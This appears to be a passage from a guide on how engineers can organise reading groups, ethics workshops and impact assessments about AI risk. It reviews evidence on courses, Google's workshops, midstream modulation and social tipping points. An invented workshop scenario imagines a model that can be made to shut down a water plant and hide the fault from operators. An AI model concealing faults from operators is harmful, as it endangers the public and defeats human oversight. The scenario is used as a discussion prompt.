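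Rappert and colleagues concluded that the seminars raised awareness effectively but inefficiently, because two people had to travel to every department. They based this on what participants said during the seminars, which doesn't show what anyone did in the laboratory a year later. The audiences also worked mostly in universities, where a seminar series is part of the job. Many companies have a weekly technical talk that could serve the same purpose, though engineers close to a launch may skip it.

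To reach more people, the organisers put a filmed seminar online and wrote a role-play for students, with parts such as a science reporter, a police officer and an eminent professor. In a trial with 22 people, the graduate students still lacked the confidence to contradict the real professors present, even when playing a part. The seminars continued, and University of Exeter's *The Life Sciences, Biosecurity, and Dual Use Research* puts the later total at over 100, in countries including Japan, Kenya, Ukraine and Argentina. It also says the organisers were moving on to national teaching programmes. IDSA (2024), an Indian defence research institute, credits experts at Bradford with the first online biosecurity course.

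### Courses and workshops for people who apply

Courses take more time than seminars and attract a different audience. BlueDot Impact has offered courses of several lengths, from *The Future of AI Course*, a free two-hour course that people take alone, to *Intro to Transformative AI*, an intensive five-day course with guided discussions. The part-time course that Jones reviewed ran from June to October 2024, with weekly readings and group discussions followed by a project of about 20 hours.

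By the eighth session, 67 percent of participants were still attending, and half eventually submitted a project. Some discussion groups became so small that BlueDot broke them up, annoying people who had to change their meeting time. Participants said the discussions helped them understand the readings and gave them a reason to read. Jones thought most had learned the techniques well but that many had not grasped why anyone considered the risks catastrophic. So a person can complete a course on AI safety without encountering the argument she would need to form a considered view.

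Reminders and deposits may reduce drop-out. *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* describes TARA, a part-time training programme whose participants included full-time software engineers. Each participant paid a bond of 150 Australian dollars and could get back 165 by attending at least 10 of 14 sessions and finishing a project. Nineteen did both. A colleague who organises a lunchtime group can't easily charge a deposit, but he can give each member a small job, such as presenting one week's objections.

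Organisers usually measure whether people enjoyed a course or what jobs they took afterwards. ARENA, which teaches machine-learning skills for safety work, reported that the 27 participants in its five-week programme in autumn 2025 rated their enjoyment at 8.9 out of 10. This is a good reason to expect to enjoy the programme, but people may enjoy a course without changing their opinions.

The claims about careers are weaker than they sound. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) examined 17 AI safety programmes, including ARENA's and BlueDot's, and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part. Only two gave the response rate for the surveys behind their results. BlueDot claimed that a quarter of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months" without publishing its method or a definition of such a role. A staff member at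 Coefficient Giving argues in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that surveys and conversations point to large effects on people now in the field. This may be right, but Coefficient Giving funds this kind of work and so has an interest in the answer.

As an inexpensive improvement, Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who just got in with those who just missed, since most of these programmes score their applicants and reject many. The two groups should be about equally able and keen, so if far more of the first group were working on AI safety 18 months later, the programme would deserve much of the credit. This comparison would still be a poor measure of what a programme does for the training-cost engineer. If she took a course, worked through the arguments and went back to her job with a clear view of what her own work makes possible, she would be counted as a failure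 because she hadn't changed careers.

A larger problem is that courses attract people who are already interested, as Jamie Bernardi, who used to run BlueDot's, acknowledged in 2024. Paid advertising doesn't easily solve this. BlueDot tried adverts on Blind, an anonymous forum popular with employees of technology companies. They cost about £805 per application, and Jones records no accepted applicants from them, whereas LinkedIn produced one accepted applicant for every £228 spent. Jones blames some of the poor results on weak wording. Still, a colleague can invite eight people by name, and paid advertising can't easily match that.

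Workshops attached to conferences are more likely to reach people who aren't already interested, because many researchers are in town anyway. FAR.AI, a research organisation that runs a series of workshops, held *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) the day before a machine-learning conference and drew over 150 people. Its San Diego event drew over 300, and *London Alignment Workshop 2026*, held over two days in March, drew more than 200. These figures don't show what attendees did afterwards. One attendee at a London workshop wrote, in *My First AI Safety Workshop*, that the talks gave a quick survey of the field but "the conversations were where the real value was". An engineer who only wants the talks may be able to watch them at home, but one whose company will pay for the trip should arrange some meetings beforehand, including one with somebody who disagrees with most of the speakers.

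| Format | Time for the participant | What anyone has measured |
|---|---|---|
| Forwarded article | 15 to 45 minutes | How much researchers liked and agreed with it; in Field's experiment, a rise in concern too small to count as an effect |
| Talk in an existing seminar slot | About an hour | What biologists knew and said during the seminar |
| Lunchtime reading group | About ten hours over six weeks (an assumption) | Nothing direct; part-time courses are the nearest comparison |
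| Part-time course | One or more hours a week for several months | Attendance, finished projects, ratings, and jobs without a comparison group |
| Conference workshop | One or two days, plus travel | Attendance, and attendees' own accounts |

An article or a talk is a sensible place to start for someone who has shown no interest, because she loses little time if it doesn't interest her. A reading group suits people who have asked a question that takes more than an hour to answer.

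### A six-week reading group for eight engineers

Suppose the training-cost engineer and seven colleagues agree to meet over lunch once a week for six weeks. The figures in this example are assumptions unless a source is named. Each session lasts an hour and needs 45 minutes of reading or writing beforehand, so the programme takes each person ten and a half hours.

| Week | Question | Preparation |
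|---|---|---|
| 1 | What do current models do that their makers didn't intend? | Part of a developer's recent safety report |
| 2 | What is the best case that more capable systems could cause a catastrophe? | One argument by a machine-learning researcher |
| 3 | What is the best case that they won't? | One argument by a sceptic of similar standing, then a vote on whether to go on |
| 4 | Would testing catch a dangerous model? | An outside evaluator's report, with a guest from the company's testing team |
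| 5 | Which other large risk should we take seriously? | A text on misuse, job loss or another field, chosen by the group |
| 6 | What do I think now? | No reading; everyone writes half a page |

The organiser should expect some people to drop out. If attendance runs 8, 7, 7, 6, 6 and 5, the group ends with just under two thirds of its members, close to the 67 percent that BlueDot still had at its eighth session. The comparison is loose, because BlueDot's participants had applied for a place, which should make them keener, while these eight see one another every day and may find it harder to stop coming. At this attendance, the engineers spend about 68 hours in total. If the organiser needs another two hours a week to choose texts and invite the guest, that rises to about 80 hours, or two working weeks for one person.

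If a manager asks what the company gets for two weeks of engineering time, the vote in week three provides part of the answer. Before the first session, the organiser announces that the group will continue only if at least five of its eight members want it to. At the end of week three, when the group has used about 45 of the 80 hours, members write down anonymously whether to go on, change something or stop. The vote comes after the sceptic's turn so that anyone who leaves then has had a chance to read both sides.

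The group is most likely to fail because the reading grows. Someone recommends a second article for week two, then a podcast, and by week four the 45 minutes have become three hours. The engineers who most need a short text fall behind first, then stay away because they are embarrassed to come unprepared. The organiser can require only one text a week and make everything else optional. He can also start each session with ten minutes of silent reading, then have people explain the argument to each other in pairs, an exercise that several BlueDot participants liked.

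The group may also attract only people who were already worried. To avoid this, the organiser should invite at least two colleagues who think the subject is overblown, and let one of them choose the text for week three. If no sceptics will come, the organiser could present the best of the material at the weekly technical talk, which people attend whatever the topic.

In the last session, each engineer reads out half a page giving her view, the best objection to it, and a result that would change her mind. Some will still be unsure, and one may be less worried after six weeks of reading. The group then decides whether it wants to pursue a question at work. If it doesn't, it should stop meeting, since people who feel free to leave after six weeks are more likely to accept the next invitation.

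## Discussing consequences as part of a team's work

Members of a reading group can find a question fascinating but forget it by the time they next plan their work, so several people have tried to raise such questions during the work itself. Facilitators at Google have held workshops for whole teams, social scientists have sat with researchers for weeks and asked about their decisions, and Deng and colleagues have designed a form that researchers fill in during a project.

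### Google's Moral Imagination workshops

Between 2019 and 2025, facilitators at Google held more than 70 moral imagination workshops with about 1,000 people from product and research teams. *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) explains how the workshops run and why some went badly. It defines moral imagination as the ability to notice that one's view of a decision is limited and to imagine other views that raise new options or considerations. An earlier paper, *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2023), presents the workshops as a complement to the company's ethics and privacy reviews.

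Teams volunteer for a workshop, which lasts one or two days. Beforehand, a facilitator holds an intake conversation with whoever requested the workshop, usually a team lead, a product manager or another member of the team. They discuss what the team is building, what it hopes to get out of the workshop, how its members treat one another, and whether anyone has pressured them to take part.

The facilitators use the answers to write a technomoral scenario, a short story set in a future where the ethical effects of the team's technology are apparent. *Moral Imagination for Engineering Teams* (Keeling, Lange and colleagues, 2024) describes how acting out and discussing such a story leads developers to examine their intentions and justify their choices.

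The workshop starts with the story. Each participant plays someone with a stake in the technology, such as a user, a member of an affected community, a regulator or an adversary, and describes the technology from that person's point of view. The participants then drop their roles and discuss which values are at stake, whose interests the technology affects, what the team is responsible for and what it is unsure about. Finally, they turn their conclusions into commitments, which Google calls Responsibility Objectives. Each one is a specific investigation, design change or review, which the team adds to a planning document it already uses, such as its quarterly goals or product requirements. A team may also decide that one of its aims isn't worth pursuing.

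Microsoft has used similar methods. Green and Lim (2021), in *4 Lessons on Designing Responsible, Ethical Tech*, mention a role-playing game called Judgment Call and a group whose members each agreed a personal goal for responsible AI with their manager at half-yearly performance reviews. These goals directly address the problem that promotion reviews ignore such work. Green and Lim credit Microsoft's efforts as a whole with several product features, but don't show what the game or the goals contributed.

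### How workshops lose engineers' trust

Lange and colleagues argue that engineers take a workshop seriously only if they trust it, and divide this trust into five parts. Relevance means engineers see a connection with their own technical decisions. Inclusivity means junior people and dissenters can speak. Agency means the participants do the thinking instead of listening to a lecture, and authority means the facilitators know enough about the technology to be credible. Alignment means the discussion supports what the team is trying to do and feeds into its work. Lange and colleagues used facilitators' notes, observation and interviews to identify 23 ways in which workshops failed. Nineteen involve one part of trust, and the other four arise where two parts conflict.

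The facilitators considered a well-fitted scenario the most important factor in a workshop's success. Generic stories failed, and so did stories set so far in the future that engineers couldn't recognise their own technology. In teams of more than 20, people participated less and made more superficial commitments, and some who had been signed up without being consulted felt that the workshop was an attack on their work. Lange and colleagues recommend groups of 8 to 16.

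Senior staff could dominate even when everyone had come willingly. In one workshop a manager presented the project's ethical considerations as justifications for decisions he had already made, and posted his reflections in the shared chat while the others were supposed to be thinking alone. The facilitators had everyone write down their answers before the next discussion and invited junior members by name to speak. By the afternoon, junior engineers were disputing the manager's account. Asking for written answers first is the safer of the two remedies, because quiet participants in other workshops gave reluctant, minimal answers when named. Teams whose members got on well sometimes agreed too quickly and discussed less.

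A facilitator can lose an engineering team's respect with one technical mistake. Halfway through one session with people who ran a complex networked system, the lead facilitator said something wrong about its architecture, and several of them visibly withdrew. Her co-facilitator, who knew the field better, acknowledged the error and explained why the ethical point still held, and the team rejoined the discussion. Lange and colleagues add that facilitators could not always recover from such failures on the same day.

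One item on their list is debatable. The facilitators counted statements like "legal would need to weigh in" as deflecting responsibility. Such statements sometimes do, but an engineer may also be right that a lawyer should decide. The workshops aim to make engineers see the ethical side of their work as their own responsibility, so the facilitators would probably record a failure if a participant thought the matter through and concluded that most of it belongs to specialist reviewers. A fairer test is whether she can name the reviewer and say what she would tell them.

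The effect of a workshop depended largely on what the team wrote down. Commitments written into project plans kept coming up in later discussions, while workshops that ended in general conversation usually had little lasting effect. One risk of fitting ethics into a team's plans, however, is that benefit to the product becomes the reason for thinking about consequences, which leaves engineers without grounds for asking whether the product should exist.

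Lange and colleagues admit that this evidence has serious limits. Only volunteers took part, all at one company, and nobody studied the teams that declined. Nobody formally measured outcomes, and facilitators followed up with teams when they could, not systematically. They were also judging their own programme, and nobody has tested whether the recommended remedies prevent the failures. The account of the failures is probably more reliable than the advice on remedies, because people who run a programme have little reason to exaggerate how it goes wrong.

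### A scenario for the training-cost engineer's team

Suppose the training-cost engineer's team of ten asks for a one-day workshop. A run now costs eight million dollars, and at the intake talk the facilitator learns that the team hopes to cut the cost by another fifth twice a year. Six such cuts would bring it down to about 2.1 million dollars (8 million × 0.8⁶) in three years. The engineers can check this calculation, so the facilitator builds an invented story on it:

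> It is October 2029, and a training run like today's costs two million dollars. Your method is no longer secret, because a former colleague explained it at a conference. A firm with 14 employees has used it to train a model about as capable as yours is now. Water companies in nine countries have bought the model to run their treatment plants. The firm never tested it for dangerous abilities. Last month a stranger found instructions that make the model shut down a plant and hide the fault from the operators. The firm has told its customers to switch the model off, but many of them have dismissed the staff who could run a plant by hand. On Monday your director asks you to tell her by Friday whether the company should publish the team's latest improvement. University laboratories want it because they can't afford to study models of this size.

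The engineers read the story and split into five pairs, which play the small firm's founder, a plant operator, a regulator, a university researcher and a resident who has never heard of either company. Some senior engineers at Google found role-play silly and some junior ones found it awkward, so the facilitator explains that the roles help them find considerations they would otherwise miss. In most cases at Google, one person who joined in wholeheartedly was enough to get the others to take part.

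After the role-play, somebody will probably object that a model three years behind the best ones can't be very dangerous, because defenders will have better tools. A colleague might reply that water companies are slow to buy new tools. The facilitator shouldn't settle this argument, but can ask which fact would help settle it, such as whether today's model, without its safeguards, can find faults in the software that controls a treatment plant. The company's testers may already know. The team might also conclude that publishing is right, because others will discover the method within a year and the universities' research would make everyone safer.

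The day should end with commitments that someone can check. "Consider the wider effects of our work" is too vague, but the training-cost engineer could commit to estimating, by the end of November, what a run would cost on chips that a small company could rent, and to sending the result to the testing team. The date matters because she once put off this question when it had no deadline. The team could also agree to tell the testers, before the launch, about any change that cuts the cost of a run by a fifth or more.

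The story is flawed because all the carelessness happens at another company, and the facilitator should point this out. In a less comfortable version, the engineer's own company continues to spend ten million dollars on each run, which by 2029 buys almost five times as much computing as the run in the story. The resulting model is far more powerful, but the testers still have three weeks to examine it. A facilitator who works for the company may prefer the first version, and so may the director. A team with time for both should also discuss the second, because it concerns a decision their own managers will make.

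### An outsider who asks about each decision

Midstream modulation spreads discussion of consequences over about three months, compared with a day or two for a workshop. The midstream is the period when researchers are doing the work, after funding and before regulators or customers deal with the results. An outsider, usually from the humanities or social sciences, follows the work and meets each researcher regularly to discuss a recent or coming decision. They cover the opportunity that led to it, what the researcher considered, the alternatives and the expected outcome. People have time to notice things between meetings.

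Schuurbiers (2011) describes in *What happens in the Lab* how he tried the method for 12 weeks at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands and 12 weeks at Arizona State University. At each university he worked closely with two doctoral students in molecular biology, spending 8 to 12 hours a week in the laboratory. He drew a chart of each project's decisions, showed it to the student, and corrected it before the next meeting.

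Most of his questions began with whatever the student was doing. He might ask why someone was wearing plastic gloves, which could lead to a discussion of whether the safety rules made sense and how colleagues ought to behave. Asking whether cells would survive in a lake brought up environmental harm. A question about ordering synthetic genes could lead to what would happen if anyone could order and assemble genes as they pleased.

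The clearest changes in conduct were in everyday lab work. When Schuurbiers told a research group that people weren't following the safety rules, a heated argument followed, partly about the lab coats that hardly anyone wore. Within days, several people were wearing them again. One student found a calculation error when he went back over his data while explaining his work to Schuurbiers and preparing a presentation. Another saw from the chart that he had taken on too many lines of research.

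On larger questions, Schuurbiers reports changes in what people thought about but not in what they did. One Delft student had chosen a mouse gene over a human one partly because he felt uneasy about putting "a piece of human" into a microbe, a reason he had not raised with his supervisors. He thought it pointless to discuss building living cells from scratch, since that was perhaps 20 years away. Schuurbiers replied that 20 years earlier, few people would have predicted that laboratories would routinely order synthetic genes. The student then said that nobody should move towards synthetic higher organisms and that extra regulation would be necessary. He may have been persuaded, or just agreeing with a visitor who plainly wanted him to think about the matter.

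Schuurbiers also interviewed four students at the start and end of the studies without meeting them in between. They could have served as a comparison, but he doesn't report whether their answers changed less.

Flipse, van der Sanden and Osseweijer (2012), in *Midstream Modulation in Biotechnology Industry*, used the method at a company, the Dutch firm DSM. Flipse met five researchers there for ten weekly discussions, with an interview before and after. All five were working on a microbe that would make a product from renewable materials. The original method covered the technical and social sides of a decision, and Flipse and colleagues added an economic side because these researchers worked for a business.

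The table adapts their scheme to the training-cost engineer's decision about whether to use her new method in every training run. The questions are invented. An outsider would choose one or two for each meeting.

| Part of the decision | Technical | Economic | Social |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | What problem does the method solve? | Who will get the savings? | Who else has been waiting for cheaper runs? |
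| Considerations | How could it ruin a run? | What has the company already promised to spend? | Whose interests have you thought about? |
| Alternatives | Is there a slower but simpler way? | Could the company keep the money? | Could the launch wait until the testers have more time? |
| Outcomes | What will it change in the next run? | What will a run cost in three years? | What could a small company do at that price? |

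The DSM researchers found it easier to name social aspects of their work by the end. At the start, the lead geneticist said he hadn't met any ethical or social issues in the past year. Three months later, he brought up the project's environmental purpose and objections to genetic engineering. Before the meetings, four of the five researchers regarded them as an extra task, but all five came to see them as part of their work. One said they saved him time elsewhere.

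The researchers acted on this awareness in more modest ways. DSM's business side had stopped the geneticist from presenting a poster at a conference. After discussing the refusal with Flipse, he looked for arguments managers would accept and eventually got permission to speak, on the grounds that the talk would convince the market that DSM's process was greener. Flipse and colleagues count this as deliberately bringing social aspects into a decision. But it was also good salesmanship, and Flipse had discussed the matter with the executives himself, so the change may not have been the geneticist's doing. Similarly, a researcher in *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration* saw public engagement as a burden at first but was planning more of it by week 12. In both cases, researchers changed how they communicate, which is easier than changing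 what they make.

Flipse and colleagues acknowledge that the five may have learned to give the answers he wanted, or enjoyed the attention, and that nobody knows whether they kept up the habit. Still, the method is worth trying even without an ethicist. The Delft student who found the error suggested that someone from outside the faculty could visit every doctoral project and keep asking "why?" In a company, an engineer from another department could do that for an hour a week, although neither study tested this.

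### The Societal Impact Assessment template

Deng and colleagues wanted a tool that researchers could use immediately, without waiting for their company to change. They went through seven versions of their Societal Impact Assessment template with the 25 industry researchers they had interviewed and 16 people experienced in impact assessment or responsible computing. The template has 16 questions in four sections. Interviewees had often confused societal impact with risks to people who take part in a study, so a short video explains that the template does not cover those risks.

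In the first section, researchers describe the project in language that a product or compliance team could understand, and list what they will release and to whom. The second covers intended uses, including any in the company's own products. In the third, they identify who might use the research or be affected by it, from individuals to whole industries and governments, and describe the best case for these groups. They then consider harm from accidental misuse, deliberate abuse and using the research exactly as intended. In the last section, they rank the possible harms by likelihood, size, concentration and how soon they might occur. They then plan a response, including how to get others to act where the researchers can't.

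Fifteen research interns at a large American technology company tried the template for a week. They spent an average of 81 minutes on it, ranging from 25 minutes to two and a half hours, and 11 of them went back to it at least once. One intern was building a tool for blind people and had assumed that it could do no harm, but found unintended consequences while filling in the template and planned to change the design. Twelve of the 15 agreed that the template had convinced or further convinced them that they should consider the harm their research might do.

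All 15 said they would recommend the template to others, but only seven agreed that they would use it again themselves. Many found it too long. One said they would fill it in if the team was going to discuss the answers in a meeting, but perhaps not otherwise. An intern working on the theory of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, thought most of the third section didn't apply and wrote just 147 words in all. The training-cost engineer could easily react the same way.

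The trial shows what interns thought of the template, but not whether their answers were good or whether they later changed their projects. It had no comparison group, so nobody knows what 81 minutes of unguided thinking would have produced. Seven interns said the template hadn't helped them overcome practical obstacles. Some of them hadn't noticed any, possibly because they were interns and not permanent staff.

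The template differs in timing and readership from the impact statements some conferences ask for. In 2020 NeurIPS required every submitted paper to include a section on the work's broader impact, good and bad. Ashurst and colleagues, cited by Deng and colleagues, analysed these statements and found that researchers had struggled with the requirement and that their reflections and remedies were uneven in quality at best. The following year the organisers relaxed the rule and made the question part of a longer checklist.

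Authors write an impact statement when the research is finished, so they can do little about a problem they discover. They also write it for reviewers who decide whether to accept the paper, which gives them a reason to play down any harm. Researchers can start the template at the beginning of a project and return to it as the work changes. The template is therefore a better design, but nobody has compared the results of the two. They may also work well together, because 14 of the 15 interns thought the template would help them write an impact statement.

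Who reads the answers may matter as much as the questions. One of the experts told Deng and colleagues that assessments at the expert's organisation improved drastically once researchers knew that their manager and some senior executives would read them. This is one person's impression, and a researcher who expects executives to read the form might leave out a harm that would embarrass the company. A team could address this by discussing its answers before sending them to management.

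### Time, permission and reach

For a team of ten, filling in the template at the interns' average pace would take less than 14 hours of engineering time in total. A one-day workshop takes about 80 hours, and 12 weekly one-hour conversations take 120. The last figure doesn't include the time of the outsider, who in Schuurbiers's studies spent around 100 to 140 hours in each laboratory to work closely with two people.

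| Method | Time for each participant | Support it needs | What people discussed or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Imagination workshop | One or two days | A lead who frees the whole team for a day, and facilitators who know the technology | Conflicts of values in the team's own systems; commitments in project plans |
| Midstream modulation | About an hour a week for 12 weeks | Managers who admit an outsider and settle confidentiality | Laboratory practice, sustainability and communication; some discussion of synthetic biology |
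| Societal Impact Assessment template | 81 minutes on average in the trial | None to fill it in; a manager or team to discuss the answers | Overlooked groups of people and unintended harms of a project |
| Conference impact statement | Not measured | None from the company, but a conference that asks for it | Reflections of uneven quality on finished research |

An engineer without her manager's support can therefore start with the template, or with just its section on potential impact if the whole form is too much. Midstream modulation is the hardest to arrange. DSM wanted a confidentiality agreement, and its managers later recognised that the work had been valuable for the five researchers but had hoped for a clearer benefit to the company. A workshop is a sensible middle course for a team whose lead is interested, especially if the main obstacle is that colleagues have never discussed the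 subject together.

None of these methods reliably moves a team from considering the harms of its own product to considering societal-scale risks. Lange and colleagues' examples include a conflict between fairness and the need to handle more users, and risks in one system's technical dependencies. At DSM, the conversation kept returning to sustainability, which was also the product's selling point. A team could deal with all of these worthwhile subjects without ever asking what happens if its technology spreads.

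This is partly a side effect of what makes the methods work. Engineers join in when a question bears on their current decisions, and Lange and colleagues found that this connection was harder to keep when scenarios were set further in the future. Commitments also have to fit into a project plan, which can include adding a test but not slowing down the race between companies. The template has room for large and distant harms, but only if a researcher thinks of them. The training-cost engineer might write in the first section that her code will stay inside the company and conclude that the rest hardly matters.

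The facilitator therefore has to bring in the larger question. One way is to start with the team's own decision and ask what would happen if every competitor did the same. Another is to ask whether people could still reverse the result after depending on it for five years. The water-plant story raises both questions while staying close to a number the engineers know well. For a payment network, the facilitator could ask what would happen if every bank adopted the same fraud filter and it failed at all of them on the same morning.

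Even then, the team will control only a small part of the solution. Lange and colleagues say that a workshop can't resolve conflicts between a company's commercial interests and the public's. The training-cost engineer's team can't decide how many companies train powerful models or how much time the testers get. But it can estimate what a run will cost in three years, send the estimate to the people who make those decisions, and ask them to reply by a certain date.

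## How small shared steps draw more people in

An engineer who sends the testers an estimate on her own is easy to overlook, and she may never send it if she thinks nobody else on the team cares. If her colleagues privately agree with her but each assumes the others don't, which is called pluralistic ignorance, their agreement doesn't help her. But if two people on a team of ten go to a lunchtime talk on the subject together, the other eight can see that they think it is worth an hour, and whoever joins them next time will stand out less. A chat channel or a question to management signed by several people can have the same effect.

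### Ten engineers and a gap

Whether such an act spreads depends partly on how many others each person is waiting for. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before she does, which is the point where the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for her. His main example was a riot, where the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows, but he also listed strikes, voting and walking out of a boring lecture. The economist Thomas Schelling was working on similar models at about the same time, and according to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, his examples included attendance at faculty seminars.

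Suppose someone proposes a chat channel about what the team's work makes possible, and the ten engineers have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The engineer with a threshold of 0 posts a question without waiting for anyone. The engineer with a threshold of 1 sees one participant and joins, and the two of them are enough for the engineer with a threshold of 2. This continues until all ten are in the channel.

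If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first engineer still posts her question, but nobody is willing to be the second participant. Two colleagues would each join once two others had, so both wait for someone else to go second.

| Team | Thresholds | Average threshold | Final number in the channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 10 |
| Second | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 1 |

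In Granovetter's own version, the same change reduced the number of rioters from all 100 people to one. He warned against inferring what individuals want from what a group does. A manager looking at the two teams' channels would probably conclude that everyone in the first was enthusiastic and that the second had one eccentric whom the others ignored, although nine of the ten engineers are the same in both teams. Even great interest doesn't guarantee that anyone will start. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) shows that if everyone has a threshold of 1, nobody moves, because each person is waiting for someone else to go first.

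Such gaps would be common in small teams. If a company drew teams of ten at random from a large workforce in which the ten thresholds were equally common, about 35 percent of teams would have nobody willing to start (0.9¹⁰). Another 13 percent would have one starter and nobody with a threshold of 1 (10 × 0.1 × 0.8⁹). So almost half the teams would end up with one participant or none.

Real people don't follow their thresholds exactly, so Macy and Evtushenko ran computer simulations in which people occasionally joined too early or too late by chance. In groups of 100 and 1,000 whose average threshold was a quarter of the group, early joiners bridged the gaps between thresholds and eventually everyone took part. Participation in groups of ten remained hard to predict, and chance behaviour reduced its standard error only from 27 percentage points to 21. Macy and Evtushenko advise leaders of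 small groups to make sure everyone shows up, especially the people willing to start.

This is a theoretical model, which Granovetter's article did not test on real groups, and an organiser has no way to look up an engineer's threshold. The model also counts only participants, although colleagues who stay away may discourage her. It is still useful to an organiser whose first invitation attracts one person, because it gives him a reason to doubt that the other nine are indifferent.

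### Whom to invite next

In the second team, any one additional participant would bring in everybody else. The person to invite next is someone who has said something like "I'd go if a couple of others were going", rather than the most senior engineer or the most stubborn sceptic. Either engineer with a threshold of 2 would have to join only one person sooner than they would like, compared with eight for the engineer with a threshold of 9.

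Her friendships may matter too. Granovetter imagined a person with a threshold of 50 percent in a crowd of 100, of whom 48 had joined. She would stay out if she counted everyone equally. But suppose she has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of whom have joined, and she counts each friend twice. She then in effect sees 63 participants out of 120, or 52.5 percent, and joins. So the organiser should think about the friends of the engineer who has already posted, as well as his own friends. Friendship can also work against the organiser, since friends who stay out count double as well. When Granovetter's team simulated friendships in the crowd that would otherwise all have joined, the most common result was a single participant.

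The organiser can also close the gap without persuading anybody. He can ask each engineer privately how many others she would want at a lunchtime session, and promise to hold it only if enough people say yes. In the second team, the engineer with a threshold of 0 and the two with a threshold of 2 could all accept a session for three, because each would have two others with her. They would never have reached three by joining one at a time. Once three people are taking part, the engineer with a threshold of 3 can join, and the rest follow. This is untested with real engineers, but it takes only a few short conversations. If too few people agree, the organiser should keep their answers private.

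A person's threshold also depends on what they are asked to do. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to need more colleagues to join a strike before they did than teachers with tenure would. An engineer on probation might come to a talk with one colleague but want to see eight other names on a letter before signing it.

### How large a minority has to be

A few people can start a channel, but changing what a whole team treats as normal conversation is harder. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested how many people it takes to overturn an established convention. They recruited 194 people online and assigned them to ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs within a group saw a picture of a face, and both people simultaneously typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost some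 if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name.

The researchers then introduced confederates, people secretly working for them, who kept using a new name. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 percent of the total, on average only 6 percent of the other participants were using the new name by the last round. In the five groups where the share was 25 percent or more, most of the others switched. Between 72 and 100 percent switched when the share was 25 to 27 percent, and all did at 31 percent. In one case, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

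The largest minority that failed was 21 percent, so the experiment places the tipping point for this task between 21 and 25 percent. Earlier estimates, from theory and from studies of women in corporate leadership, had ranged from 10 to 40 percent. Centola and colleagues don't expect 25 percent to be universal.

In a team of ten, 25 percent would mean three people, but the experiment only loosely resembles a workplace. Participants' only reason to prefer one name to another was the money they earned by matching. An engineer who avoids talking about large risks may have a deadline to meet or a promotion to protect, and three persistent colleagues won't remove either. In the groups described in the supplement by Centola and colleagues, anyone could meet anyone else. At a company, people mostly talk to the same few colleagues, and one remark from the director may outweigh a month of lunch conversations.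 Participants also didn't know how large their group was, whereas colleagues soon notice when the same three people raise a subject every time, and may discount it.

More importantly, the confederates changed what people did without giving them a reason to believe anything. Nobody came to think that the new name was the true one. The experiment is relevant to whether engineers treat large-scale risk as an acceptable topic at lunch, but it doesn't show how anyone forms a considered view of that risk. Centola went further in Research Live's *Tip the balance*, saying that big changes to remove sexism from office culture are possible "if only a few more people join the cause", but the experiment didn't test that.

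In the groups that failed, a few participants switched to the new name, but they all went back to the old one. So if two engineers raise the subject for months without effect, a third might still make a difference. They probably also gain more from one colleague who keeps coming than from eight who come once.

### Small requests before larger ones

An organiser usually hopes that someone who comes to a talk will later do more. In what psychologists call the foot-in-the-door technique, a small request prepares someone for a larger one. The name comes from two experiments that Freedman and Fraser published in 1966. Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study* covers the original paper in detail.

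In the first experiment, the researchers telephoned 156 housewives in Palo Alto, California. The large request was to let five or six men spend two hours in the house counting and classifying household products. Of the women who had been asked three days earlier to answer a few questions about soap, 52.8 percent agreed to the visit. The figure was 33.3 percent for women who had only been asked whether they would answer such questions, 27.8 percent for those who had only heard the survey described, and 22 percent for those who had received no earlier call.

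In the second experiment, researchers asked residents for a small favour and returned two weeks later to ask whether they could put a huge, badly lettered sign about safe driving in the front garden. Fewer than 20 percent agreed if nobody had visited them before. Among those first asked to display a three-inch sign about safe driving, 76 percent agreed. Other small requests, such as signing a petition to keep California beautiful, raised agreement to 47 percent.

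These percentages include everyone the researchers approached, even those who refused the small request. In the telephone study, only about two thirds had agreed to answer the soap questions, and nobody who refused them later accepted the visit. So nearly 80 percent of those who answered the questions must have agreed to the visit. Comparing that figure with the 22 percent would be wrong, because people who agree to a survey are more obliging to begin with. Organisers make this mistake when they credit a reading group for every member who later signed a letter.

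Later studies found much smaller effects. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, combined earlier experiments and found a correlation of 0.17, even under the best conditions, between receiving a small request first and agreeing to the large one. If half of all participants agreed to the large request, a correlation of that size would mean that roughly 58 percent of those who had received the small request agreed, compared with 42 percent of those who hadn't. The technique worked only for requests that served a good cause, and the time between requests made no difference.

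Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, found an effect of 0.44 standard deviations in studies that asked people to help, volunteer or give to charity. That is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.21, so the two reviews roughly agree.

In *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski (2020) report less encouraging results from a direct replication of the household-products study in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either country. They add that no one has obtained an effect as large as Freedman and Fraser's since the original study. People may have become warier of letting strangers into their homes, which would make this request a poor test of the general idea.

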